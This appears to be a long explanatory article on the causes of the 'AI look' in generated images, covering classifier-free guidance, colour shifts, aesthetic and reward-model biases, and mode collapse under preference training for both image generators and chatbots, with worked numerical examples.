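GPT-4o had the opposite problem. Yan and colleagues found that it often returned a sharp, detailed picture even when they asked for a blurry one, and that it exaggerated details such as the fine wrinkles on Einstein's face. They suspect a built-in step that enlarges and sharpens the picture. Part of their evidence comes from a detector for traces of enlargement, but they report its accuracy on GPT-4o's pictures as 99% in the text and 78% in a table, so it is hard to know how far to trust it.

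Texture is still a problem for OpenAI. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) promises "more natural lighting and richer textures" in the version released that September. Some Reddit users complained about the new version's noise patterns, and TechRadar's *‘The noise patterns are awful’* agreed after testing it.

### The yellow cast

The most widely noticed colour fault of 2025 was a yellow tint that had nothing to do with medium brightness. People began remarking on it soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March. According to Know Your Meme's *AI Art Becoming Yellow*, the complaint went viral in May, and developers released tools for removing the tint, including UnYellowGPT. Some early posts also blamed DALL-E and Midjourney, but TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* describes the tint as very specific to ChatGPT.

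The best measurement comes from Freepik, a company that sells AI image tools. For *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling*, it asked GPT-4o to copy a set of pictures exactly. The copies were slightly darker than the originals in red, green and blue, and blue fell the most, which makes a picture look yellow. To correct this, Freepik first tried adding a constant to each colour, such as 12 for blue and 5 for red, but this overcorrected some pictures and undercorrected others. Multiplying each colour by a fixed factor worked better. Freepik doesn't state how many pictures it tested, and it was promoting its own correction tool, but anyone with access to the model could have repeated the experiment.

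The proposed causes are guesses. Yan and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o favoured yellow, orange and warm lighting when the prompt didn't specify colours. They suggest that its training data contained too many warm colours, or that the model learned a stylistic preference from that data, but they didn't test either idea.

Freepik's experiment makes it less likely that GPT-4o's colour shift comes only from a tendency to generate warm scenes. A model with that tendency should still be able to copy a picture of a grey street, but GPT-4o changed the colours even when the scene was fixed. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether training made the tendency strong enough to override an instruction to copy, or whether something went wrong when the system converted pictures to its internal code and back.

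It is also unclear whether Images 2.5 still has the tint. "More natural lighting" could mean that OpenAI has removed it, but someone would have to repeat the copying test on the new model to find out.

*CoDA* (2026) describes oversaturation and shifts in hue as common in modern generators, not just one company's. The researchers made more than 60,000 pictures with each model and compared their colours with those of real photographs. The photographs had smooth, broad distributions of colour, while the generated pictures had more irregular ones. The difference remained when the researchers paired each photograph with a generated picture of the same scene, so the choice of subjects didn't cause it. The comparison doesn't show what causes the strong colours, but other experiments point to guidance.

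### How guidance works

A diffusion model often follows its prompt only loosely. To strengthen the prompt's influence, developers train the same network to work both with a caption and without one. At each step of generation, the program runs the network both ways. The difference between the two estimates is the effect of the prompt, and the program multiplies it by a number g:

v = v(without prompt) + g × [v(with prompt) − v(without prompt)]

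Collecting the terms gives the usual form:

v = g × v(with prompt) + (1 − g) × v(without prompt)

Here v is the network's estimate of how the picture should change at that step. With g = 0 the program ignores the prompt, and with g = 1 it uses the network's ordinary estimate for that prompt. Above 1, it goes further than that estimate. Lin and colleagues used g = 7.5 for Stable Diffusion.

The same formula applies to the estimated brightness of a pixel. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt "a snowy field" and 0.3 with it, where 1 is pure white. At g = 7.5, the guided estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. At g = 12, it is 1.4, which is brighter than pure white.

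Guidance has an intended effect on probabilities too. In a diffusion model, the estimates correspond to slopes of the logarithm of probability, so weighting them by g and 1 − g amounts to aiming for

p(picture | prompt)^g × p(picture)^(1 − g)

By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^g, which favours pictures whose prompt is easy to guess. If two pictures would be equally common without a prompt, but a viewer would caption one "fire engine" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, the first is 1.5 times as likely as the second at g = 1. At g = 5, it is about 7.6 times (1.5^5) as likely, so unusual-looking fire engines become rarer.

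Guided generators don't reach this target. Pfrommer and colleagues review earlier proofs that the formula holds for finished pictures but fails for the noisy intermediate ones, so errors build up from step to step. The actual result of guidance has to be calculated separately.

### A worked example with two modes

Pfrommer and colleagues found an exact answer for a simplified case. The possible pictures form several clusters equally far from a central point when there is a prompt, and a single blob around that point when there isn't. The researchers chose this arrangement because generators usually make much cruder pictures without a prompt than with one.

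In the simplest example, each result is a single number, which could stand for any feature, such as how far the light in a portrait leans towards blue or orange. With the prompt, half the results cluster around −3 and half around +3, each cluster with a variance of 1. Without the prompt, all the results cluster around 0, also with a variance of 1.

Guidance multiplies both the centres and the variance of the clusters by g. At g = 3, the centres move from −3 and +3 to −9 and +9, and the variance of each cluster grows from 1 to 3, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.73. The program would produce this distribution if it started from noise with a variance of 3. But it starts from noise with a variance of 1, so large starting values are too rare, and results that depend on them seldom appear.

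A weight corrects for this:

W(x) = √g × exp(−(g − 1)/2 × z²)

The z for a result x is the point on a standard normal curve with the same share below it as x has in the magnified distribution.

The points 9 − √3 and 9 + √3 are one standard deviation to either side of +9, and the magnified distribution is equally dense at both. Half of that distribution belongs to the cluster at −9 and lies below both points. The inner point, 9 − √3, also has 16% of the upper cluster below it, for a total of 57.9% of the distribution. This gives a z of 0.20 and a weight of about 1.66. The outer point has 84% of the upper cluster below it, for a total of 92.1%, which gives a z of 1.41 and a weight of about 0.24. Because of these weights, results at the inner point end up about seven times as common as results at the outer one.

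The same formulas show where a given starting value ends up, with and without guidance.

| Starting noise | Result at g = 1 | Result at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.67 | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| 1.41 | 4.0 | 9.4 |

These starting values mark the lower edge, middle and upper edge of the range that produces the central 68% of the upper cluster. Guidance moves the middle of the cluster from 3.0 to 8.1, five standard deviations beyond the centre of the original data. The range widens only from 2.0 to 2.7, so the variety relative to the cluster's distance from zero halves.

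A guided generator therefore produces results that are more extreme than the data and also more alike. The mean and mode of the original data would both be far from 8.1. This is another answer to Steyerl's puzzle of how a statistical process can end up at extremes: guidance exaggerates whatever separates the prompt from everything else.

The weight is highest for the output generated from a starting noise of exactly zero. In this symmetrical example that output is 0, where there are almost no samples, so each cluster shifts inwards but keeps its share of the samples. In a real generator, the image generated from zero noise usually belongs to one of the clusters, and that cluster's share can grow.

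Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the weighting never gets narrower than one of the original clusters, however large g becomes. Guidance therefore reduces variety but can't shrink it to a single picture.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that all the clusters and the blob without a prompt have the same shape and size. The researchers consider this unrealistic for the blob, since real pictures made without a prompt should vary more.

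### Tests on real image generators

The team then looked for the same effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2 Klein and two smaller models they had trained on labelled photographs. They made 10,000 pictures for each prompt or label at each guidance setting. Some requests were as simple as "strawberry", while others described a scene, such as a ceramic teapot on a wooden table.

They grouped the unexaggerated pictures (g = 1) into clusters. As they raised g, each cluster moved in the direction the theory predicted, away from the average picture made without a prompt. There was no overall shift along randomly chosen directions. The clusters also became lopsided, leaning inwards like the one in the example.

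Testing the pull towards a single picture was harder. A starting noise of exactly zero often gave flat or striped images, because the networks had never been trained on such an input. So the researchers removed only the coarse part of the noise, which determines the layout, and kept the fine part. The more of the coarse part they removed, the more the pictures converged on what they call "a canonical, centered composition". If guidance pulls ordinary pictures towards that composition, it may be one reason so many AI images put the subject in the middle, as Midjourney did with its armadillo.

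The last test used prompts that allowed two versions, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. Each guidance setting, g, was tested with the same 512 starting noises, and another model labelled the resulting pictures. As g rose from 1 to 12, the version that appeared in the nearly noiseless picture became more common, but the other version didn't disappear. The paper's main chart shows the five prompts with the largest increases, so the typical effect is smaller than the chart suggests.

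Another experiment started FLUX.2 Klein from stronger noise, as the magnified distribution would require. The resulting pictures had obvious defects but looked more varied in layout and style than the ordinary ones. This supports the idea that the mismatch in starting noise causes some of the sameness.

### When guidance removes variety

In the example with two equal clusters, neither one gains. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) shows what happens when one is larger. Suppose 70% of the results belong at +3 and 30% at −3, so their average is 1.2. While the noise is still heavy, the network can't distinguish the clusters, so it moves everything towards the average, and guidance multiplies that target by g. At g = 3 the target is 3.6, well to the larger cluster's side.

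When the noise has fallen enough for the clusters to separate, most runs are already on the larger cluster's side, and they stay there. At this middle stage, guidance moves runs faster towards the nearest cluster but doesn't move them from one cluster to the other. The smaller cluster still exists, but few runs get close enough to reach it.

In the final steps, guidance makes the results within each cluster more alike. Jin and colleagues tested this by starting runs from identical noise and disturbing them slightly halfway through. When guidance was very strong in the late steps, the pictures ended up with nearly the same fine details despite the disturbance. Strong guidance in the early steps reduced the overall variety of the pictures.

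This explains part of what the training data can't. A diffusion model that reproduced its data faithfully would show the rarer version 30% of the time. Strong early guidance makes that version rarer still, so the more common one appears almost every time. The same process could turn a common symbol for freedom into the only one a generator draws, although nobody has tested that on GPT-Image-2.

### Why strong guidance saturates colours

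*Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) measured the colour saturation of pictures generated by several models at guidance settings of 5, 10 and 15. Average saturation rose from 0.32 to 0.35 to 0.39 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and from 0.31 to 0.34 to 0.39 for Stable Diffusion XL. Stable Diffusion XL's pictures also became less like real photographs, with FID rising from about 91 to 113.

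To find the cause, they split the network's estimates into fine detail and broad areas of colour. The pictures were still oversaturated without the fine detail, so the problem had to lie in the broad areas. They then separated the areas where the estimate barely changed between steps from those where it changed a lot. Removing the estimate in the steady areas reduced the oversaturation, while removing it in the others didn't, and sometimes ruined the picture.

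Their explanation is that small pushes in the same direction add up. For example, a patch of sky with a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, might get a push of +0.004 at each of 25 steps. Without guidance, it ends at 0.6. If guidance multiplies each push by 10, it reaches 1.5, which is above the maximum, so the patch turns solid white. Where the pushes alternate between up and down, they largely cancel out, so multiplying them does little harm.

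The arithmetic is simpler than a real generator, where the network makes a new estimate after every step and could correct an excess. Song and Lai illustrate their removal experiments with only a few pictures, and they describe the build-up as a possible root cause. But as their explanation predicts, Stable Diffusion 2.1's saturation at a setting of 15 fell from 0.39 to 0.32 when they weakened the steady areas during generation. Ordinary guidance produces the same saturation at a setting of 5.

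Lin and colleagues had run into the same problem while fixing the brightness flaw. As they brought the last noise level closer to pure noise, guidance became very sensitive, and the pictures tended to be overexposed. The flaw had probably hidden this, because a model that keeps all its pictures at medium brightness can't make them far too bright. They reduced the contrast of each guided estimate to match the estimate without guidance, but this made the pictures too plain, so they used a blend of 70% corrected and 30% uncorrected estimates.

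Users can lower the guidance setting in many open generators, but the pictures may then follow the prompt less closely. Other generators don't offer this option. Developers often train a faster model to imitate the guided output of a slower one, and Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the faster model inherits any distortion that guidance introduced. Its pictures can be oversaturated and repetitive even though it doesn't use guidance itself.

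## How do taste scores and human ratings shape AI images?

Guidance exaggerates whatever look a generator has learned. Developers influence that look with programs that predict how much people will like a picture. They use these programs first to choose training pictures and later to train the generator.

Krea, which makes AI image tools, blamed much of the AI look on this practice when it released FLUX.1 Krea, a generator designed to avoid the look, in July 2025. According to a summary in LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, Krea thinks developers focused on tests of ability, such as drawing a horse riding an astronaut, and neglected style. It also thinks that when they did measure style, they relied on a few biased automatic scores.

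### Choosing the training pictures

One of these scores comes from the LAION aesthetic predictor, which developers commonly use to find attractive training pictures. (LAION is a non-profit group that publishes huge datasets of web pictures.) Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, describe it as a linear model built on CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP turns the picture into a list of numbers, e, and the predictor multiplies each number by a fixed weight, w, and adds up the results:

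score = w_1 × e_1 + w_2 × e_2 + ... + a constant

The caption plays no part in the score, so a passport photo and a perfume advertisement have to meet the same standard.

A filter based on such a score changes the mix of pictures in the training data. Suppose 10% of web pictures have a blurred background, and the filter keeps 40% of those but only 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 pictures, it keeps 40 with a blurred background and 90 without, so the share of blurred backgrounds rises from 10% to 31%. A generator that reproduced the filtered data would produce blurred backgrounds about three times as often as they appear on the web.

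LoraAI reports that Krea found the LAION predictor strongly favours pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, very soft textures and bright images, which is close to a description of the AI look. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) cites a study by Taylor and others in which the predictor also gave women systematically higher scores than men. In the paper's own tests on edited faces, the predictor's scores tended to rise with blond hair and earrings and fall with a moustache.

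Some of the ratings behind aesthetic scores come from DPChallenge, a website where photographers have rated each other's pictures since 2002. In *Eyes wide shut*, Jolin describes how researchers copied 250,000 of its pictures in 2012 to teach computers which images look best. Biographical details shared by members show that most of the pictures were by middle-aged men from the United States. Leonardo Impett, who teaches digital humanities at Cambridge, says the favourites included landscapes with "wildly saturated skies", moody black-and-white scenes and animals, but "virtually no people".

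The saturated skies match the AI look, but the lack of people is inconsistent with a preference for women, which probably came from other ratings or from CLIP itself. For example, if soft light and portraits of women often occur together on the web, the same CLIP numbers may reflect both. A weight that raises the score for soft light would then also raise it for images of women.

Many aesthetic scores also miss fine detail. They are adapted from versions of CLIP that work on pictures of only 224 by 224 pixels, so the program first shrinks a typical 1,024 by 1,024 picture. Each pixel of the small version replaces about 21 in the original, and most pores, film grain and cloth texture disappear. These scores can hardly penalise waxy skin, because it looks much like natural skin at that size. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's post, adds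 that these scores struggle to rank pictures from the stronger recent generators.

Lee, Millon and colleagues object in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that quality filters may also reject pictures for motion blur or softness that the photographer intended. For Krea's next generator, they used quality scores only to remove extremely poor pictures.

### What raters are asked to judge

Reward models also score pictures, but they take the prompt into account and usually learn from people's choices between generated pictures. What they learn depends partly on the instructions those people received. PickScore was trained on choices from a web app whose users typed a prompt and clicked the picture they preferred. ImageReward's raters first scored each picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked the pictures overall. HPSv2's raters ranked groups of pictures,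 giving quality priority over the match to the prompt.

The developers of HPSv3, a later version, were selective about raters and ratings. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that about 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40, and that each had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time to qualify. The developers then trained the model only on pairs of pictures for which they were more than 95% confident that raters agreed. This removes mistakes, but also the pictures people disagree about, where unconventional tastes would show up.

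### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether people confuse an attractive face with a good picture. They had 47 participants rank 20 sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the pictures by quality and others by aesthetic preference. Participants also rated each face's attractiveness. The researchers compared the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain AI flaws.

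Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher, even when the instructions mentioned only quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings, which would exaggerate the link.

This bias could distort the leaderboards that developers use to advertise their generators. Sites such as LMArena ask visitors to choose between two pictures, then use those choices to give each generator an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a leaderboard from their participants' rankings. When they entered less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. When the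 real faces were more attractive, the real faces led by only about 12 points, though the attractiveness gap was also much smaller.

To test reward models, the team edited 100 photographs of faces, changing 40 features one at a time, and produced 16,000 pictures. In four of the five models, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other feature did. The exception was ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal taste. That may explain the difference, but the models differ in other ways too. HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness in unedited photographs, at 0.35 in each of two datasets.

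### What happens when a program maximises the score

A correlation doesn't show how a score changes images when it is used to guide their generation. Mannering's and Abdel Magid's teams therefore both repeatedly adjusted the random noise an image starts from to raise its score, without changing the generator.

Mannering and colleagues started with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The faces from one generator, PixArt-α, matched the prompt well at first, averaging 0.15 on an automatic attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds of adjustment to raise the HPSv2.1 score, they averaged 0.87. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward pictures that match the prompt, but it scored attractive faces higher even though the prompt specified an unattractive one.

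Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", and chose starting static that produced a person from a particular group. Raising the HPS score turned 89% of the non-White people White, according to an automatic classifier, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for plain CLIP. White people nearly always stayed White. In a separate test with prompts that did specify race and gender, raising the PickScore made pictures more sexual. The share a classifier flagged as unsafe for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

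The reward models don't all shift gender in the same direction. ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women into men. But when Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small face generator with PickScore, the faces became younger, more female and more attractive. These results came from training the models, so the effect isn't limited to adjusting the random noise an image starts from.

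Abdel Magid and colleagues also compared scores for pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. Pictures tended to score higher when the person's gender matched that of most workers in the job shown in the United States. Training a generator on such scores could lead it to show the usual kind of person even more often than its data does.

### Dark, blurred and unhappy pictures

Guo and colleagues argue that these scores suppress dark, abstract or unpleasant pictures even when a user asks for them. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite each one to include qualities that rating guidelines describe as bad, such as blur, darkness or clashing colours. Ten generators made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. The researchers then tested whether reward models could pick the picture that better matched the rewritten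 caption. A large language model supplied the correct answers, and its judgements agreed well with people's.

CLIP, without any training on preferences, chose correctly 91% of the time, and BLIP, a similar network, 97% of the time. All the reward models did worse, although several are built on CLIP or BLIP. Understanding the captions was therefore not the main difficulty. The table compares these results with the correlations that Mannering and colleagues found for attractive faces.

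| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness | Correct choices for rewritten captions |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 57% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 71% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. PickScore strongly favoured attractive faces but usually identified the unconventional picture, so a model can be biased towards attractive faces without much bias against unconventional pictures.

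The team also edited pictures of happy faces to make them angry, fearful or sad. When the prompt was for an angry face, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score only 19% of the time. It scored the matching face higher 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness, while BLIP did so at least 79% of the time for all three emotions.

Real photographs also scored poorly. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects, and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each. The clean pictures scored an average of 5.9 points higher on HPSv3, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompts asked for the effects. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while typical attractive AI images score between 10 and 15. This comparison is looser than the one with photographs because the painting and the AI images had different prompts.

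Generators trained on such scores show some of the same preferences. DanceFlux is a version of the open generator Flux that was trained further with HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. For about 64% of the rewritten captions, its picture matched the request no better than its picture from the original caption did. It could still draw happy faces, but usually failed with angry, fearful and sad ones. In a conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report that it also turned prompts about war, pollution and censorship into more polished images.

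The effect on generators was less consistent than the effect on scores. Guo and colleagues compared three generators trained for aesthetics with their original versions. All three made more conventional pictures from the rewritten captions than the originals did, but only two matched those captions significantly less often. The third, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with PickScore, matched them about as well as its original version.

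Guo and colleagues don't consider the reward models faulty, because developers built them to predict what most people like. They also accept that a generator may follow majority taste by default, but they argue that this taste shouldn't override an explicit request. The results for HPSv3 and DanceFlux show this happening.

### How one kind of picture takes over

Reinforcement learning can turn a reward model's slight preference into near-total uniformity. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in GRPO, a common training method. The generator makes a group of pictures from one prompt, and a reward model scores each picture separately. Training then makes pictures that score above the group's average more likely.

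Suppose the pictures fall into several kinds. If w_k is the share of kind k and r_k is its average score, the shares change according to what mathematicians call the replicator equation:

dw_k/dt = w_k × (r_k − average score of all the pictures)

Take a prompt for a portrait, with only two kinds of result. Soft studio portraits score 8.1 and grainy snapshots score 8.0. At first, 20% of the pictures are studio portraits, so the average score is 8.02. Studio portraits are above that average and become more common, while snapshots are below it and become rarer. The average cancels out when we compare the two growth rates, which leaves a simple formula for the odds of getting a studio portrait:

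odds at time t = starting odds × exp((8.1 − 8.0) × t)

The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The unit of time is arbitrary and depends on how fast the generator learns.

| Time | Studio portraits | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 65% | 35% |
| 40 | 93% | 7% |
| 60 | 99% | 1% |

The snapshots disappear even though they score almost as well as the studio portraits and were four times as common at the start. Training maximises the average score, which is 8.1 for studio portraits alone and 8.05 for an even mixture. Someone who asked for ten portraits might well want a few snapshots among them, but the reward model scores each picture separately, so a snapshot earns no extra points for being different from the other nine.

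GRPO also divides each picture's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step the replicator equation leaves out. In a group of ten with two studio portraits, the standard deviation is 0.04, so each studio portrait gets (8.1 − 8.02) / 0.04 = 2 and each snapshot gets −0.5. If the studio portraits had scored only 8.01, the results would have been the same. Real scores also vary within each kind of picture, which weakens the effect, but GRPO can still amplify a very small preference.

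Liu and colleagues saw the expected loss of variety when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux with reward models. For the prompt "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute", the trained generator returned nearly identical expressions and camera angles. When they added a bonus for rarer kinds of picture and changed how they restrained the training, the images stayed more varied at similar quality, which supports their explanation.

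Liu and colleagues' comparison runs may show more collapse than is typical, because they left out a penalty that developers often add for moving too far from the original model. The penalty can stop the collapse partway, but they omitted it because it slowed the improvement in quality. They also argue that the usual penalty works poorly because it is weakest in the early, noisy steps that settle the layout. In their measurements, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety.

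### Does merging tastes please nobody?

Krea also blames merging different people's tastes. In its example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings. A generator trained on both users' choices would produce a compromise that satisfies neither. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* lists the symptoms of such compromises, including simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures.

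This sounds like averaging, but according to the same notes, post-training is "all about mode collapsing", which is selection. An example with invented ratings out of 10 shows how both can happen.

| Kind of picture | First user | Second user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Minimalist drawing | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Pleasant stock photograph | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The reward model averages the ratings, and reinforcement learning then selects the kind of picture with the highest average. The generator ends up making only stock photographs, which are a third kind of picture rather than a blend of fashion photography and drawing. Both users find them acceptable, but neither likes them best.

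Merging tastes doesn't always produce a compromise. If both users had given the stock photograph a 5, it would have come last, and even a slight majority of fashion lovers would have made fashion photographs the winner, leaving about half the users very happy. Krea's argument therefore works only if there is a kind of picture that most people like fairly well and few dislike. Glossy, well-lit pictures of attractive people are a plausible candidate.

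Most reward models learn from choices between pictures, which show less about how strongly people feel than ratings do. If both users always chose the picture they rated higher, every pair in the table would be tied, and the stock photograph would have no advantage. A filter like the one for HPSv3 would discard all three pairs because the users disagree. The model would then learn only from preferences that nearly everyone shares, perhaps for sharp pictures over blurred ones. This could also produce a bland style, even without averaging opposed tastes.

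Krea trained FLUX.1 Krea on ratings that followed one deliberate artistic direction. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* says people preferred it to earlier open generators and liked it about as much as the company's own closed model, FLUX1.1 [pro]. That suggests a narrower taste needn't make a model less popular, but it doesn't show that merging many people's tastes produces images nobody likes. Black Forest Labs helped develop the model, and its announcement gives no figures.

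Guo and colleagues found that, of four Flux models, FLUX.1 Krea followed their rewritten captions best. But Krea was built from a raw version of Flux that hadn't gone through the usual aesthetic training, and this may explain the result just as well as its training toward a consistent taste.

### What the training improves

Developers have good reason to train generators on ratings, because a generator that has learned only from web pictures is unreliable. *Recurring bigasp flesh monstrosities*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have to remove some of a generator's possible outputs because many are mangled bodies, even though this makes the generator less creative.

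For Krea 2, released in 2026, Lee and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning on a small set of attractive pictures reduced the excessive saturation and texture problems of earlier versions. Training for taste can therefore correct part of the AI look as well as cause it. After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning brought pictures made without guidance much closer in quality to guided ones.

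During reinforcement learning, the team used separate rewards for aesthetics, following the prompt, rendering text, and avoiding structural errors. They added the last one because training only for aesthetics and prompt following could produce pictures that looked good at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. Anatomy therefore improved because of this reward rather than the taste score. The report doesn't give before-and-after figures for these improvements.

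Guo and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of reward matters more than reinforcement learning itself. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained to follow prompts, with no reward for beauty, handled the rewritten captions slightly better than the original model did.

Krea 2 reached the top ten on the text-to-image leaderboard of the firm Artificial Analysis. High ratings show that people like the pictures, but the ratings are weaker evidence of quality than they seem, because raters also favour attractive faces.

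Even Krea's team had to work against a loss of variety. Krea 2 uses a language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones. Lee and colleagues found that this model could settle on one safe, high-scoring style. When they gave too little weight to a reward for variety, the pictures quickly became more alike.

An image model can make conventionally attractive pictures by default and still make unattractive ones on request. In Guo and colleagues' tests, pictures from Google's Nano Banana averaged about 12.1 on HPSv3 for ordinary captions and 2.7 for the rewritten ones. DanceFlux's average fell only from 13.9 to 12.8.

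## Why does training on human ratings favour the most typical text?

Reinforcement learning can turn a reward model's slight preference for one kind of portrait into a generator that draws almost nothing else. Chatbots go through similar training, often with a penalty that limits how far they move from their starting point. This penalty lets researchers calculate the result of ideal training. If raters prefer familiar text even slightly, the trained model would favour the outputs that were already most likely much more strongly than before.

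### Reward minus a penalty

The standard objective in preference training is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

The reference model is the model as it was before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones:

KL = sum of p_new(y) × ln(p_new(y) / p_ref(y))

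The sum covers every possible response y to a prompt. Developers include the penalty because reward models are imperfect, and training on the score alone can make the model worse at things the reference model did well, such as writing coherent sentences.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1.0 and 1.1, and the reference model gives each of them half the time. Always giving the better one would raise the average reward by 0.05. The divergence from the reference model would be ln 2, or 0.69, so with β = 0.02 the penalty would be only 0.014. The model therefore does best by giving the better response almost every time.

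The exact solution is

p_new(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives a short proof. If we call this solution the target, the objective can be rewritten as

β × ln Z − β × KL(new model, target)

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the new model matches the target exactly, so matching the target is the best possible result. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same solution.

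Z cancels out when we compare two responses:

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

The table shows what happens to two responses that start out equally likely when one has a reward 0.1 higher.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | more than 10^43 | practically 100% |

A gap of 0.1 is tiny. Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters prefer one response to another with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−difference in reward)). For a gap of 0.1, that is 52.5%. With β = 1, the trained model would therefore give the better response about as often as raters prefer it. With β = 0.02, it would almost never give the other one, although nearly half of the raters' choices favoured it. (Some developers rescale their rewards, so a given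 β can be stricter in one project than in another.)

### A slight preference for the familiar

The formula shows that small differences in reward matter, but not which responses get the higher rewards. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically favour typical text. In their example, a chatbot is asked five times for a joke about coffee and tells the same one each time, about a coffee that files a police report because it got mugged.

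They use a base model's log-probability for a text as a measure of how typical it is, and assume that

reward = true quality + α × ln p_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the typicality bias. (They also include a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the solution gives

p_new(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good responses, so the new probability of each is proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + α/β.

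With α = 0.08 and β = 0.02, the power is 5. Suppose a base model knows four equally funny jokes about coffee.

| Joke | Before training | Fifth power | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.01024 | 79% |
| B | 30% | 0.00243 | 19% |
| C | 20% | 0.00032 | 2% |
| D | 10% | 0.00001 | 0.1% |

Raters with this bias would hardly notice it, since they would prefer joke A to joke D in only about 53% of comparisons. But training makes A about 1,000 times as common as D, up from four times.

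Temperature also raises probabilities to a power, and a power of 5 corresponds to a temperature of 0.2. But temperature applies to one token at a time, while this sharpening applies to whole responses and remains in the model after training. The sharpening only has an effect if some responses start out more likely than others. If the four jokes had started at 25% each, they would have stayed there, however strong the bias.

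### How strong is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on several findings from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure (the mere-exposure effect), and they see text that is easy to process as truer and better. They also overestimate how common something is when examples come to mind easily, and accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe. Because these findings are about people in general, the team also looked for the bias in actual ratings.

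One study used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then tested whether the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

Raters did favour more predictable text. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When a response went from one standard deviation less predictable than its rival to one standard deviation more predictable, its chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. A second analysis, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

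Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 using the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, which is the sum over all its tokens. The estimate therefore has to be divided by the number of tokens, which gives an α of 0.0057 for a 100-token response. With β = 0.02, the power is then only about 1.3, and the four jokes would end up at 44%, 30%, 18% and 7%. Using 0.57 without this conversion would wrongly give a power of about 30. With β = 0.001, the converted α would give a power of 6.7, enough for severe collapse. The estimate therefore supports the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the penalty and the length of the responses.

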